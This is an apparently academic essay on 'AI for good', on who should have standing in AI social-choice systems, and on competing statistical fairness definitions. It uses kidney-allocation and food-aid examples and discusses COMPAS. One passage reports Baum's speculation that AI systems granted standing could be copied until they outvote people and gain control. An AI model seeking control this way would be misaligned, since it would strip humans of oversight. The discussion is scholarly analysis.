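A harsher charge is that "AI for good" mainly serves its sponsors. VentureBeat's *No AI is not for social good* (2019) complained that Facebook, Google and Microsoft marketed their work this way without explaining what made it good, as though working on health or criminal justice were enough. Hernández Jurado and Maitra (2025), in *The 'AI for Good' Agenda*, extend the charge to governments and political movements. Their clearest example is a system meant to predict which girls would become pregnant as teenagers, deployed in Argentina in partnership with Microsoft. They argue that it treated pregnancy as an individual risk, and so drew attention away from poverty, sex education and access to contraception.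 It also gave Microsoft information about the lives of poor girls. Some of its supporters openly opposed abortion, and the announcement came in 2018, while Argentina was debating whether to decriminalise abortion.

They add that Microsoft's Project Ellora employs rural workers in India to record speech in local languages. Many of these workers have no smartphone or internet access, so they are unlikely to use whatever the company builds from the recordings.

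The Argentine case shows that a project can serve its sponsors' interests under the name of social good. It can't show how common this is, because Hernández Jurado and Maitra chose cases that journalists or academics had already publicized. They also describe projects that challenge powerful interests, such as drone maps of the Borneo rainforest that help stop illegal clearing for mines and palm oil. A project isn't bad just because its sponsor gains from it. Microsoft could profit from a speech system that also helped millions of people, although the workers who supplied the recordings would have good reason to ask for a share of the profit.

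### Who sets the agenda

In an early attempt to study the field more systematically, Berendt read 99 papers, abstracts and slide sets from four conferences and summits on AI or data science for good in 2017 and 2018. The vast majority had one social goal and one computational goal, and did not consider framing the problem another way. In most, the problem came from a partner outside the university, such as a city council or health agency, which usually also supplied the data. Only one described a process in which several stakeholder groups helped define the technical problem.

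Berendt called the survey exploratory. Many of the items were short, and published accounts often omit the alternatives researchers abandoned. Still, the survey suggests that in those years the owner of the data often decided what counted as social good, at least according to the published accounts.

Interviews can reveal what published accounts leave out. For *Come to us first* (Lin, Karusala and colleagues, 2024), one researcher interviewed 16 people from charities, international bodies and government agencies for about an hour each in 2023. Together, the interviewees had worked on 14 AI projects in fields such as farming, health and refugee aid.

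Funders strongly influenced which problems the projects tackled, which solutions they tried and how long they lasted. One organisation sent several ideas to a technology company offering a grant. The company passed over the one the organisation cared about most and chose another. The grant paid for three months of work by a student team, which published a paper on its model, but nobody ever used the model. Another interviewee described building a data platform for humanitarian aid with all the features the funder wanted, and warned that such a platform may never work in the field because nobody else wants it.

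University partners had their own priorities. An organisation working on Indigenous languages wanted to know how many people in the community used the model, but the partnership produced publications instead. The organisations also contributed a lot of unpaid or little-noticed work. One team measured grass at about a thousand points to train a system for judging the quality of grassland, but the funding ran out before anyone could deploy it.

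Only two of the 14 projects went into use: a chatbot that answers farmers' questions, and a platform that helps government agencies detect misinformation during elections. The platform used a simple linear regression, a basic statistical method, because a more advanced tool would have needed highly trained analysts. In both cases the organisation had started the project, helped lead it and obtained training for its staff. Lin and colleagues conclude that community organisations should co-lead projects from the start.

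That is sensible advice, but there is little evidence that it leads to deployment. Seven of the interviewees had started their projects on behalf of their organisations, and two of those projects were deployed, compared with none of the other seven. That difference could easily be chance. Some of the projects were also still running, so more may have been deployed since.

The evidence about funders is better, because several people from unconnected projects described the same pressure. But only 14 of the 50 organisations the researchers approached replied, and the researchers did not interview the funders or the technologists. Some organisations themselves wanted AI because it was new, or hoped that a famous university's name would help them win grants. A charity's staff may also want different things from the people it serves, which matters for deciding whose views should count.

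### When nearly everyone shares the goal

"Good" is often vague, as the critics say, but not always. Nearly everyone wants fewer women to die in childbirth, whatever they think of Microsoft or utilitarianism. A midwife doesn't need a theory of justice to know that stopping a haemorrhage is good, and a system that helps her do it is good even if its sponsor benefits from the publicity. Saving her patient is good by the standards of total welfare, the capabilities approach and the UN goals.

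People who agree on a goal can still disagree about priorities. Everyone in the health district can want fewer complications but disagree about whether to help the most women or the women in most danger. They can also disagree about how much to spend on childbirth when other patients are waiting for cancer treatment.

People may also share a goal but disagree about the means. In Argentina, many opponents of the prediction system presumably wanted fewer teenage pregnancies too. They disagreed with its supporters about surveillance, contraception and abortion, and a more accurate model would not have reduced that disagreement.

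A choice also has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative it rules out. The phone service prevents 90 complications, but the midwives would have prevented 40 in the hills for the same money, so choosing the phone service over them prevents only 50 more. If a third programme, such as training clinic staff, could prevent 100 for the same price, the phone service would be the wrong choice even by the standard of total welfare. It would still appear successful in a trial that compared it with doing nothing.

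## Whose views count

The health district counted complications among the women who give birth there, but left out their babies, as well as women from the next district who use the same clinics. Someone chose whom to count before anyone compared the two programmes. Deciding who should count is a question of standing, a term Baum takes from law, where it means the right to take part in a case. Baum adds that designers can't avoid this question by maximising total welfare instead of using votes, because they would still have to decide whose welfare to include.

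### Five electorates for one waiting list

Imagine a national health service building a model to rank patients for donated kidneys. A thousand people are waiting, and about 120 kidneys become available each year. The service could give each kidney to the patient who would gain the most years of life from it, or to the patient who has waited longest. Suppose the first rule suits the 400 younger patients and the second suits the 600 older ones.

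Different principles for choosing the voters produce different electorates, which may prefer different rules. If the patients vote, the rule favoring the longest wait wins 600 to 400. Surgeons might prefer the other rule, because they dislike putting a good kidney into someone who may soon die of something else. Taxpayers might want whichever rule saves more money on dialysis, the machine treatment that keeps patients alive while they wait. Donors may care most about how long the kidney lasts.

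| People should have a say if... | Who decides about the kidneys | Who might have no say |
|---|---|---|
| the decision affects their interests | patients, their families, living donors | taxpayers whose bill stays the same |
| the decision binds them | patients on the list, staff who must follow it | a patient's husband |
| they know enough to judge well | surgeons, kidney doctors, statisticians | most patients |
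| they pay for it | taxpayers | patients too poor to pay tax |
| an elected body already represents them | citizens, through parliament | foreign residents on the list |

The case for knowledge depends on there being a right answer. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, connects it with the view that democracy is valuable because it reaches correct decisions. Condorcet showed that if independent voters are right more often than not, a majority of them does better still. Three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time produce a correct majority with probability

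0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648,

and with 101 such voters the figure is about 98 per cent. But if each is right only 40 per cent of the time, three voters do worse than one, and adding more makes things worse again. That is a good reason to let surgeons and statisticians estimate how long a kidney will last, since later records can show whether they were right. No record can show that surgeons are better than chance at judging whether a patient's age should count.

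Paying for something also justifies a limited say in it. Arrhenius argues in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* that people in the far north of Sweden should have no say in planning Stockholm's bus routes, but have some claim to influence whether their taxes subsidise those routes. Taxpayers could likewise help decide how much to spend on transplants without deciding which patient gets one first.

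### How far "affected" reaches

Many theorists of democracy favour some version of the first principle in the table. In Arrhenius's wording, the people whom a decision relevantly affects ought to have influence over it, and how much influence should depend on how much it affects them. Not every effect is relevant. ANU's *Thesis Proposal Review* gives the example of Sherlock, who bets Mycroft £500 that Mary will accept John's offer of marriage. Her answer affects Sherlock, but he has no right to influence it. Similarly, a shareholder in a dialysis company may lose money when more patients receive kidneys, but hardly anyone would give her a vote on the waiting list.

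The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the all-affected principle, followed consistently, would in principle give almost everyone on earth a vote on almost every decision, wherever it is made. He accepted that this is not feasible. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, sets out the reasoning. If only the people a decision actually affects could vote, nobody would know who was entitled to vote until the vote was over, because one option might affect only A and another only B. The electorate must therefore include everyone whom any option could affect. Those options include other uses of the same resources. An hour of a surgeon's time could go to a hip operation instead of a transplant, and the money could go to schools or foreign aid.

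Arrhenius replies that we need only compare the available options. Suppose one policy is worth 10 to group X and −10 to group Y, while another is worth 5 to X and 0 to Y. Group Y has 10 units at stake whichever policy wins, so it belongs in the electorate from the start. People who would have something at stake only if the options were different don't belong in it.

Arrhenius's reply works once somebody has fixed the options. If the choice is between two rules for ranking transplant patients, the electorate is mainly those patients and their families. If anyone may also propose closing the transplant unit and spending the money on cancer, the electorate should include cancer patients too. Whoever writes the list of options therefore has a large part in deciding who votes, and the reply leaves open who should write it.

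Restricting the vote to people whom the decision binds can leave out others with a great deal to lose. Sweden built its Barsebäck nuclear plant just across the water from Copenhagen, and Swedish law on running the plant did not bind the Danes who would have suffered from an accident. Still, the restriction looks like a way to keep the electorate small, and it has a good historical record. Lagerspetz cites Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that if women could go to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature.

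On a natural reading, the principle is broad. Arrhenius points out that Sweden's seat-belt law binds even someone who never travels by car, because it would apply if he did. The kidney ranking binds every healthy citizen in the same sense. Goodin has since argued, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), that this principle too would extend the vote far beyond national borders, because states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for crimes such as counterfeiting the state's currency.

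Goodin thought that including too many people does no harm, because those with nothing at stake would vote at random and their votes would cancel out. Lagerspetz doubts this because people also vote from prejudice or mistaken ideas of their own interests. In his example, a decision affects 1,000 voters and does not affect another million. If 50.1 per cent of the million vote against the affected group, their majority of 2,000 defeats that group even if it is unanimous. Random votes don't reliably cancel out either. If the million voted by tossing coins, the gap between the two sides would typically be around 1,000 votes, and the unanimous group would still lose about one time in six.

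Arrhenius treats the principle as an ideal for comparing real arrangements, just as a utilitarian can judge laws by their effect on welfare without calculating the effects of every act. Lagerspetz answers that an ideal with no boundaries is little help in drawing them. Even if a vote of all humanity is impossible, a national vote may not be the next best thing, because the reasons against the first may also count against the second. This is a serious problem for close cases but not for easy ones. For example, an electorate that omits the patients is bad on almost any version of the principle.

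### Voting on who may vote

If the surgeons demand a vote on the kidney rule, the patients could hold a ballot on whether to admit them. But that ballot would need its own list of voters, and so would any ballot on that list, without end. Theorists call this the boundary problem. Frederick Whelan, who gave the problem its classic statement in 1983, concluded that democratic theory cannot solve it.

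Arrhenius answers that Whelan has no reason to demand a vote at the start, because who is affected is a question for argument and evidence. Democrats don't need to settle it by voting, just as utilitarians don't settle what well-being is by asking which definition would produce the most of it. This removes the logical puzzle, but reasonable people will still disagree about the evidence, and someone will have to act on one answer.

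In 2004 Arrhenius also suggested that the regress obviously ends once everybody is included. The later paper withdraws the suggestion, because nothing guarantees that the electorate grows at each step. The patients might vote to let the surgeons decide, and the surgeons might vote to hand the decision back.

Random selection makes a large electorate manageable. The health service could draw 100 people by lot, so that officials could not hand-pick them, and give them time to study the question. But a lottery needs a register to draw from. If the service draws from a million citizens, the expected number of kidney patients among the 100 is 0.1, so most panels would contain none. To guarantee patients a place, the service must decide how many seats each group gets, which again means deciding whose views count.

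A legal mandate stops the regress by relying on an authority that already exists. *The boundary problem in democratic theory* (Song, 2012) argues that the state should determine who belongs to the people who rule. This is sensible for most public projects. A health ministry has legal powers, voters can remove the government behind it, and a software team has no good reason to reopen the question of who is a citizen. The arrangement fails when the harm crosses a border. Arrhenius imagines Americans voting between two nuclear test sites, one where the fallout would hit Nevada and one where it would hit only Mexico. The vote could be outrageous even if it followed all the state's rules.

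The service could also start with a broad electorate and revise it later. British history suggests that starting narrow is risky. *Proximity Principle, Adieu* describes how middle-class men who gained the vote in the nineteenth century were reluctant to extend it, since each new voter would dilute their own power. People wrongly included may also resist giving up their votes. Still, starting too broad is usually the safer mistake, because people wrongly left out can't take part in the next revision and must rely on others to let them in.

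Another approach is to protect outsiders through justice instead of giving them votes. *Defining the demos* argues that any group may run its own affairs but should not be allowed to harm those outside it, just as individuals are free to act as long as they don't injure others. On the waiting list, a ban on racial discrimination could protect a foreign resident better than one vote among a million. Someone still has to decide what counts as harm, and every rule for allocating 120 kidneys leaves some people waiting who would have received one under a different rule. Rights can rule out the worst rules, but the patients will still want a say in choosing among the rest.

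### Children, future people and animals

Some of the people with the most at stake can't take part at all. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and that leaving them out may be unfair and can skew the result because young people often hold different views. Baum worries more about future generations, because parents usually look after their children's interests, but people tend to care less about the distant future, even though the people who will live in it could vastly outnumber those alive now. Baum gives the example of a driverless car that learns from its passengers how fast to go. A study Baum cites found that energy use per mile could vary by 13 per cent depending on how such cars are programmed. If passengers are in a hurry, other people, including those not yet born, would have to live with the pollution.

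The kidney model affects future patients through its data. If the service gives no kidneys to people over 70, it will have no records of how they fare after a transplant, so a model trained on its data in ten years will have little basis for recommending transplants for people that age.

The question of standing arises for animals even when nobody intends it. Robots already manage livestock in some places. Baum argues that robots that learned their values only from people could continue the cruelty of factory farming, while robots that also learned from the animals might treat them better or decide that the animals should be set free. If the health service began breeding pigs for their kidneys, it would face a similar choice about whether the pigs have standing.

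Baum suggests that those who cannot speak be represented by a proxy, someone who tries to describe the views they would express if they could. Researchers can also observe a cow's behavior or scan its brain, but they have to make sweeping assumptions to infer its values from the results. People not yet born cannot be observed at all, so a proxy may be the only option for them.

Lagerspetz objects to calling this participation, because a representative normally draws authority from people who can choose and dismiss her, and the unborn can do neither. He allows that appointing someone to speak for them may still lead to better decisions. That seems right. A proxy for future patients could point out the gap in the data, which nobody else may have noticed, but she shouldn't cast a billion votes on their behalf.

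### A voice, a vote and a weight

People with standing need not have an equal vote. Arrhenius lists other kinds of influence: a weighted vote, a veto, a place in the discussion, or a right to make proposals. This lets him answer a well-known objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. If four men propose to one woman, her choice affects all of them, yet nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Arrhenius says she should have a veto and the suitors should be free to plead their case. In the kidney case, a patient should be able to refuse an operation whatever the majority thinks, and surgeons can advise on the ranking rule without voting on it.

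Where people do vote, Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, hold that the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how much that decision affects her interests. If sᵢ is person i's stake, one simple version gives her a share of the total weight equal to

wᵢ = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ).

Suppose each of the 1,000 patients has a stake of 100 units, and each of a million taxpayers has a stake of 0.05. The patients then hold 100,000 of the 150,000 units, or two thirds of the weight. If each taxpayer's stake is 0.2 instead, the patients' share falls to one third. Nobody can measure stakes precisely enough to tell 0.05 from 0.2, so whoever estimates them could decide the vote. Weighting votes by stake is more useful for rough judgments, such as that a patient should count for far more than a taxpayer.

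Voting weight can also be a poor measure of influence. Arrhenius uses one definition on which a voter has influence if her vote decides the result in at least one possible pattern of votes. Suppose patients hold 49 votes, donors 49 and surgeons 2, with 51 needed to win. If each group votes as a block, any two groups can win together, so the surgeons have as much power as the patients. If two votes moved from the donors to the patients, the patients would have 51 and could decide every result alone.

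Bachmann and colleagues take up the same issue for AI systems. Social choice theorists often require that a rule treat all voters alike, a condition called anonymity. Bachmann and colleagues doubt that it suits AI, because a system may affect some stakeholders much more than others. A system could also satisfy the condition by ignoring everyone equally. They suggest that the weights given to stakeholders may need to change from one stage of development to the next. They propose setting these weights by a further democratic decision, to stop developers from overriding the public with technical arguments.

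Deciding how much weight each group gets brings back the boundary problem. The groups could choose the weights themselves, as participants in one food-rescue project did, but someone must then decide how much each participant's opinion about the weights should count.

Bachmann and colleagues leave the developer out of the stakeholders in their mathematical model of a finished system, because the organisation in control already decides how the system responds to everyone else, which makes its position very different from a voter's. This prevents the developer from having a vote as well as control, but does not reduce its control. The health service would have no vote on the kidney rule, but it would still write the software and could still choose which two rules to put to the vote.

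### Changing the voters to change the result

If a system follows the views of a population, anyone who can change the population or its views can change what the system does. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, calls this manipulation if it moves the result towards what that person wants. While designing the system, people can give standing only to their allies, ask loaded questions, or divide voters into districts that favour one side. Once it is running, someone might kill opponents, keep them from taking part, or force them to adopt different values.

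Because several ways of choosing the voters are ethically defensible, designers can work out which one will produce the result they want and then defend that choice without appearing to do anything improper. For example, a health service that privately prefers to maximise years of life could give the vote to surgeons and cite their expertise.

In one of Baum's worst cases, a country builds a powerful AI system that will follow the values of everyone alive, and a rival with a stronger army kills that country's people so that the system will follow the rival's values. This is speculation, since no such system exists, and Baum says the few systems built on social choice so far were mainly for research. Baum's historical example is harder to dismiss. Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on future generations and the natural world, and Baum argues that they would make up a much larger share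 of humanity if colonisers had not killed so many of them. A system that simply averages the views of people living now would therefore give Indigenous values less weight than they would have had without those killings.

Something similar could happen on the waiting list without anyone intending it. Suppose the service adopts the rule that favours younger patients, and 70 of the 600 older patients die each year while waiting. Patients who receive a kidney keep their vote. Leaving aside newcomers and deaths among the young, the rule has 400 supporters and 390 opponents after three years. It would have lost the first vote by 200, but it would now win by 10 because 210 of its opponents have died.

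If AI systems themselves ever gain standing, their owner could easily change the electorate by copying the software until the copies outnumbered everyone else. In the 2020 paper, Baum finds both options troubling, because refusing AI systems standing just because they would outvote everyone could be unjust, while granting it could hand them control. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy would avoid the dilemma by never building AI systems that merit standing, though Baum warns that this could mean giving up some of the most capable ones.

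Not all manipulation in Baum's broad sense is bad. The campaign for women's suffrage changed who voted, and teaching ethics changes what people value. Baum offers three grounds for judging whether manipulation is good or bad: whether the society's existing process of collective choice supports it, whether it improves how the system selects, measures or combines views, and whether some independent ethical theory approves of it. The second ground can fail to rule out even murder. If standing belongs to all living adults, killing an opponent breaks no rule about whose views count, because the dead have no standing. The objection to murder then has to come from the law or from ethics, and only from ethics in a country whose people did not choose its laws.

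Baum therefore suggests combining social choice with a standard that does not depend on votes. For example, a system might mainly pursue total welfare and follow people's views wherever doing so reduces welfare only slightly. The health service could adapt the idea by guaranteeing every patient on the list some minimum chance of a kidney and deciding the rest by vote. A majority could then make the older patients wait longer without taking away that minimum chance.

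## Choosing a definition of fairness

Even when people agree what a system is for and whose views count, its mistakes can fall mainly on one group. Suppose the food-aid agency has built its model for finding households that no longer qualify. The agency's list contains 600 refugee households and 600 local ones. A fifth of the local households no longer qualify. Among the refugee households the share is half, mostly because somebody has found work since they registered. When the model flags a household, the agency suspends its parcels until the family proves it still qualifies.

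Each household belongs in one of four cells, depending on whether it really qualifies and whether the model flags it.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No longer qualifies | True positives: 210 refugee, 84 local | False negatives: 90 refugee, 36 local |
| Still qualifies | False positives: 140 refugee, 56 local | True negatives: 160 refugee, 424 local |

The model is wrong about 230 refugee households and 92 local ones. Whether that makes it unfair depends on which cells one compares.

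### Five definitions and the complaints behind them

Four common definitions each require one rate from this table to be the same for both groups.

| Definition | What to compare | Refugee | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal flagging rates | Flagged households, as a share of all households | 58.3% | 23.3% |
| Equal false positive rates | Flagged households, as a share of those that still qualify | 46.7% | 11.7% |
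| Equal false discovery rates | Households that still qualify, as a share of those flagged | 40% | 40% |
| Equal false negative rates | Households the model missed, as a share of those that no longer qualify | 30% | 30% |

Equal flagging rates, also known as demographic or statistical parity, would address a complaint from refugees as a group, who lose their parcels two and a half times as often as locals. Anyone can check whether the rates are equal without knowing which flags were right. This is a practical advantage because measures based on errors need a reliable record of the correct decisions, and Bargh (2026) notes in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that such a record is not always available. But more refugee households have in fact stopped qualifying, so to equalise the rates the agency would have to suspend more locals or overlook more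 refugees, regardless of the evidence about each family.

A refugee mother who still qualifies for parcels is four times as likely to lose them as a local mother who also still qualifies. Requiring equal false positive rates would address her complaint.

Equal false discovery rates protect families that the model has flagged. If flags on refugees were wrong more often than flags on locals, the agency would be suspending refugees on weaker evidence. Here 40 per cent of flags are wrong in both groups, so neither group is suspended on weaker evidence than the other.

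Who would want equal false negative rates depends on whether a flag brings a burden or help. A flag from the food-aid agency is a burden, so refugees who no longer qualify could object if the model caught them more often than locals who also no longer qualify. When a flag brings help, the people the model misses lose out. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a school that uses predictions to offer tutoring and may pass over a student who badly needs it.

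Calibration, the fifth definition, applies to the scores before anyone sets a cut-off. Among households with a score of 0.6, the same share in each group should have stopped qualifying. This addresses the complaint of a family whose score overstates the chance that it no longer qualifies. Calibration also matters to the caseworker who reads the scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that she would have an incentive to treat the two groups differently if the same score meant different things for each.

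*Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) notes that people often use "calibration" to mean equal false discovery rates too. A system can have one without the other. Suppose the agency flags everyone who scores above 0.5, and all the flagged refugees score 0.9 while all the flagged locals score 0.6. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, 10 per cent of the flags on refugees will be wrong, compared with 40 per cent of the flags on locals. Calibration also doesn't protect against a bad label, such as the hospital software's use of spending as a measure of need.

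### Why the definitions conflict

Two of these definitions came into conflict in a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a program that many US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) recounts the dispute. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were not arrested again within two years, the program had wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk 1.9 times as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label meant a similar probability of reoffending for both groups. Both were right about the figures, but ProPublica was comparing false positive rates, while Northpointe was comparing false discovery rates.

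Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this was no coincidence. Her argument uses the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR) and the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flags that are correct, or one minus the false discovery rate. In a group of N people, the base rate p is the share who actually have the property the system is meant to detect.

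1. There are pN people with the property, and the system catches a share 1 − FNR of them. That gives pN × (1 − FNR) correct flags.
2. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones.
3. The wrong flags all fall on the (1 − p)N people without the property, so dividing by that number gives the false positive rate.

Putting the steps together,

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

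In the food-aid example, PPV is 60 per cent and FNR is 30 per cent for both groups, but the base rates are 50 and 20 per cent:

- Refugees: 0.5/0.5 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.7 = 46.7 per cent
- Locals: 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.7 = 11.7 per cent

Only the first factor differs, and it is four times as large for refugees. The agency can't remove the gap without giving up one of the other two equalities.

It could keep 60 per cent of flags correct and bring the refugees' false positive rate down to 11.7 per cent. But the model would then have to miss 82.5 per cent of the refugee households that no longer qualify, compared with 30 per cent of the local ones. Alternatively, it could try to build a model with the same two error rates for refugees as for locals. About 86 per cent of flags on refugees would then be correct, compared with 60 per cent of flags on locals, so flagged locals could complain that their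 flags were more likely to be wrong.

The trade-off was also severe for COMPAS. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants were recorded as reoffending. Equalising the false positive rates while keeping flags equally reliable for both groups would have meant missing about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend.

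### What the impossibility results prove

Chouldechova's result concerns yes-or-no predictions. If two groups have different base rates and flags are equally reliable for both, the groups can't have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes an exception for a perfect classifier, but some imperfect classifiers are exceptions too. If every flag is correct, the false positive rate is zero in both groups, whatever their base rates. Such a system could miss 30 per cent of the positive cases in each group and still have equally reliable flags and equal error rates across the groups.

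Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, using three conditions. The first is calibration in each group, so that a score of 0.6 means a 60 per cent chance of having the property being predicted. The second is that people who have the property get the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same requirement for people who don't have it. All three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

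A short version of the proof needs only averages. Let a be the average score of people with the property and b the average score of people without it. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p = p × a + (1 − p) × b, and therefore b = p / (1 − p) × (1 − a).

For the refugees this gives b = 1 − a, and for the locals b = (1 − a) / 4. Both can be true only if a = 1 and b = 0, which means that the model gives everyone the right answer with certainty.

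These theorems don't establish which condition matters most, and Kleinberg and colleagues say they are not recommending one. The theorems also give no reason to think human judgement would be fairer, because they hold however the scores are produced, including when caseworkers produce them.

The theorems also take the recorded outcomes as given. Chouldechova warns that courts observe new arrests, not new crimes, and cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more readily, comparisons of error rates may mislead. If the agency audits refugees more thoroughly, part of the gap between 50 and 20 per cent may come from the audits.

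*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) compares three requirements: that scores have the same distribution in both groups, so that both are flagged at the same rate; that scores have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome; and that a given score means the same thing in both groups. When base rates differ, no useful score can satisfy more than one of these unless it predicts perfectly.

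Their main theorem is that whenever two groups' data differ at all, a system can pass any finite list of fairness tests and still fail another. For example, the agency might equalise overall flagging rates and then find a gap among families with five or more children. This is a good reason to distrust a certificate of fairness. But under the theorem, any difference between the groups' data counts as possible unfairness, and some differences may not matter to anyone.

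### How close a system can get

A practitioner may accept rates that are nearly equal. Bell and colleagues studied how often a system could nearly equalize false positive rates, false negative rates and the reliability of flags across groups at the same time. Allowing a margin of five percentage points, they found many solutions when the groups' base rates differed by up to 10 points, and in some cases by up to 20.

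The food-aid figures show why the size of the gap in base rates matters. Suppose the agency accepts a PPV of 65 per cent and a false negative rate of 35 per cent for refugees, each five points away from the figure for locals. The refugees' false positive rate falls to 35 per cent, still far above the locals' 11.7. But if the locals' base rate were 40 per cent instead of 20, their false positive rate would be 31.1 per cent, and the two groups would be within five points of each other on all three measures.

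Bell and colleagues also tested real data on school exams, loans, diabetes and American households. They looked at 32 combinations of an outcome and a characteristic such as sex or race, and in 29 of them they found a selection of people that came close enough to equality on all three measures. They were more likely to find one when selecting only a few people, because a well-calibrated model makes fewer mistakes among its highest scores. That is encouraging for projects with small budgets, such as the one with 100 phone calls a week.

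However, Bell and colleagues searched for these selections using the true outcomes, which a real model has to predict. They showed that fair selections exist, but not how to find a model that would make them. A five-point difference can also affect many people. In a programme with 100,000 families who still qualify in each group, it could mean 5,000 more wrongful suspensions in one group than in the other.

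Matsui Smola and Smola calculate how much inequality a useful system must accept. For yes-or-no decisions, add the gap in flagging rates to the larger of the gaps in the two error rates. The total must be at least

(difference in base rates) × (1 − FNR − FPR),

using the error rates of either group. With the locals' error rates, that is 0.3 × (1 − 0.3 − 0.117), or 17.5 percentage points. The agency's present system has a total of 70 points, 35 from each gap. Most of that inequality exists because the model is much worse at judging refugees, and better information about refugees might reduce it. The agency should try that before concluding that the mathematics leaves it no choice.

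### Letting the harm decide

The agency still has to decide which inequality to accept. One way is to consider how each kind of error affects people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive means locking up someone who would not have offended. For a clinical score that a doctor compares with a single cut-off, it recommends calibration. Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates suit hiring and admissions but are hard to justify when predicting crime. If the food-aid agency took this approach, it would probably equalise false positive rates, because a wrongful suspension leaves a family short of food.

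This is sensible where one kind of error is clearly worse, but less helpful when both do serious harm to different people. A judge who releases a dangerous defendant may expose someone to violence, and Chouldechova cites estimates that such a mistake costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false positive. People who accept those estimates may choose a different definition of fairness for the same court than people who care most about due process.

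Equalising error rates doesn't necessarily help refugees. The agency could equalise both rates by making its model less accurate for locals, until it wrongly suspended 224 local families instead of 56. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who reviewed fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, makes a similar point in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*. She says there are "a billion ways" to make an algorithm select equal numbers of men and women, and they may not match the reason for wanting equality. So the agency should limit the total number of wrongful suspensions as well as the gap between groups.

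*Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) proves that fairness definitions based on benefits instead of errors can also be incompatible when they measure those benefits against different baselines. For instance, if one group could gain at most 10 units from a programme and another at most 20, giving each group 8 units is equal in amount, but the first group gets 80 per cent of its possible gain and the second only 40 per cent.

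### Letting the affected people decide

If experts can't derive the right definition from the context, perhaps the people the system affects should choose it. Researchers have studied what those people would choose and found very different results.

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, recruited 100 online workers for a scenario about predicting crime and another 100 for one about predicting skin cancer. Each participant answered up to 20 questions. For each question, they saw ten imaginary people, what really happened to them, and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms, then chose which algorithm was more discriminatory. The software selected each new question to distinguish between four definitions of fairness: equal flagging rates, equal accuracy, equal false discovery rates and equal false negative rates.

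Equal flagging rates best matched the answers of 80 per cent of participants in the crime scenario and 73 per cent in the cancer scenario. The researchers had expected people to care about error rates in the crime scenario and accuracy in the cancer scenario. A smaller test, with 20 people per scenario, displayed the relevant rates on screen so that participants didn't have to work them out. Equal flagging rates still best matched the answers of 17 of the 20 on crime, but only 9 of the 20 on cancer.

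This finding is weaker evidence for equal flagging rates than it appears. The four definitions did not include equal false positive rates, the standard ProPublica said COMPAS failed to meet. When the researchers replaced equal flagging rates with other definitions, they couldn't confidently match most participants to any of them. People may also have counted flags because counting is the easiest thing to do with a picture of ten faces. The participants had nothing at stake, and 74 per cent described themselves as liberal.

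In a separate survey in the same study, participants chose between more accurate and more equal algorithms. The most accurate algorithm was right 94 per cent of the time overall, 99 per cent for men and 89 per cent for women. The most equal was right 86 per cent of the time for both. Participants gave accuracy more weight when the algorithm predicted skin cancer than when it predicted flu. This makes sense, since the most equal algorithm was less accurate for women as well as men.

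In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) gave people much more freedom. They recruited 30 people without AI training for individual sessions of nearly two hours about a system that rates borrowers as good or bad credit risks. Participants chose which of 20 characteristics the system should treat fairly. For each one, they picked one of eight definitions of fairness or made their own, and said how much unfairness they would tolerate. The researchers analysed 128 pairings of a characteristic with a definition, made by 26 of the participants.

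Nobody chose equal flagging rates. Participants most often chose counterfactual fairness (31 times), which requires that the result stay the same if, say, an applicant's age were different and nothing else changed. Participants' own definitions came second, with 28 choices. Most of these combined existing definitions, such as counterfactual fairness and an equal chance of approval for people who really are good credit risks.

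The participants also did several things that a simple vote on definitions would miss:

- Twenty of the 26 used different definitions for different characteristics.
- They cared about far more than the characteristics that discrimination law protects. Fifteen wanted fairness between people who had given a telephone number and people who hadn't.
- They were strict. Those who wanted equal error rates for foreign workers would tolerate a gap of only 3.2 per cent on average, while developers commonly accept about 10.
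- Ten of them changed their priorities as they worked.

The researchers left four of the original 30 out of the analysis because these four judged fairness by whether the system used the right information about a person's ability to repay, rather than by comparing outcomes.

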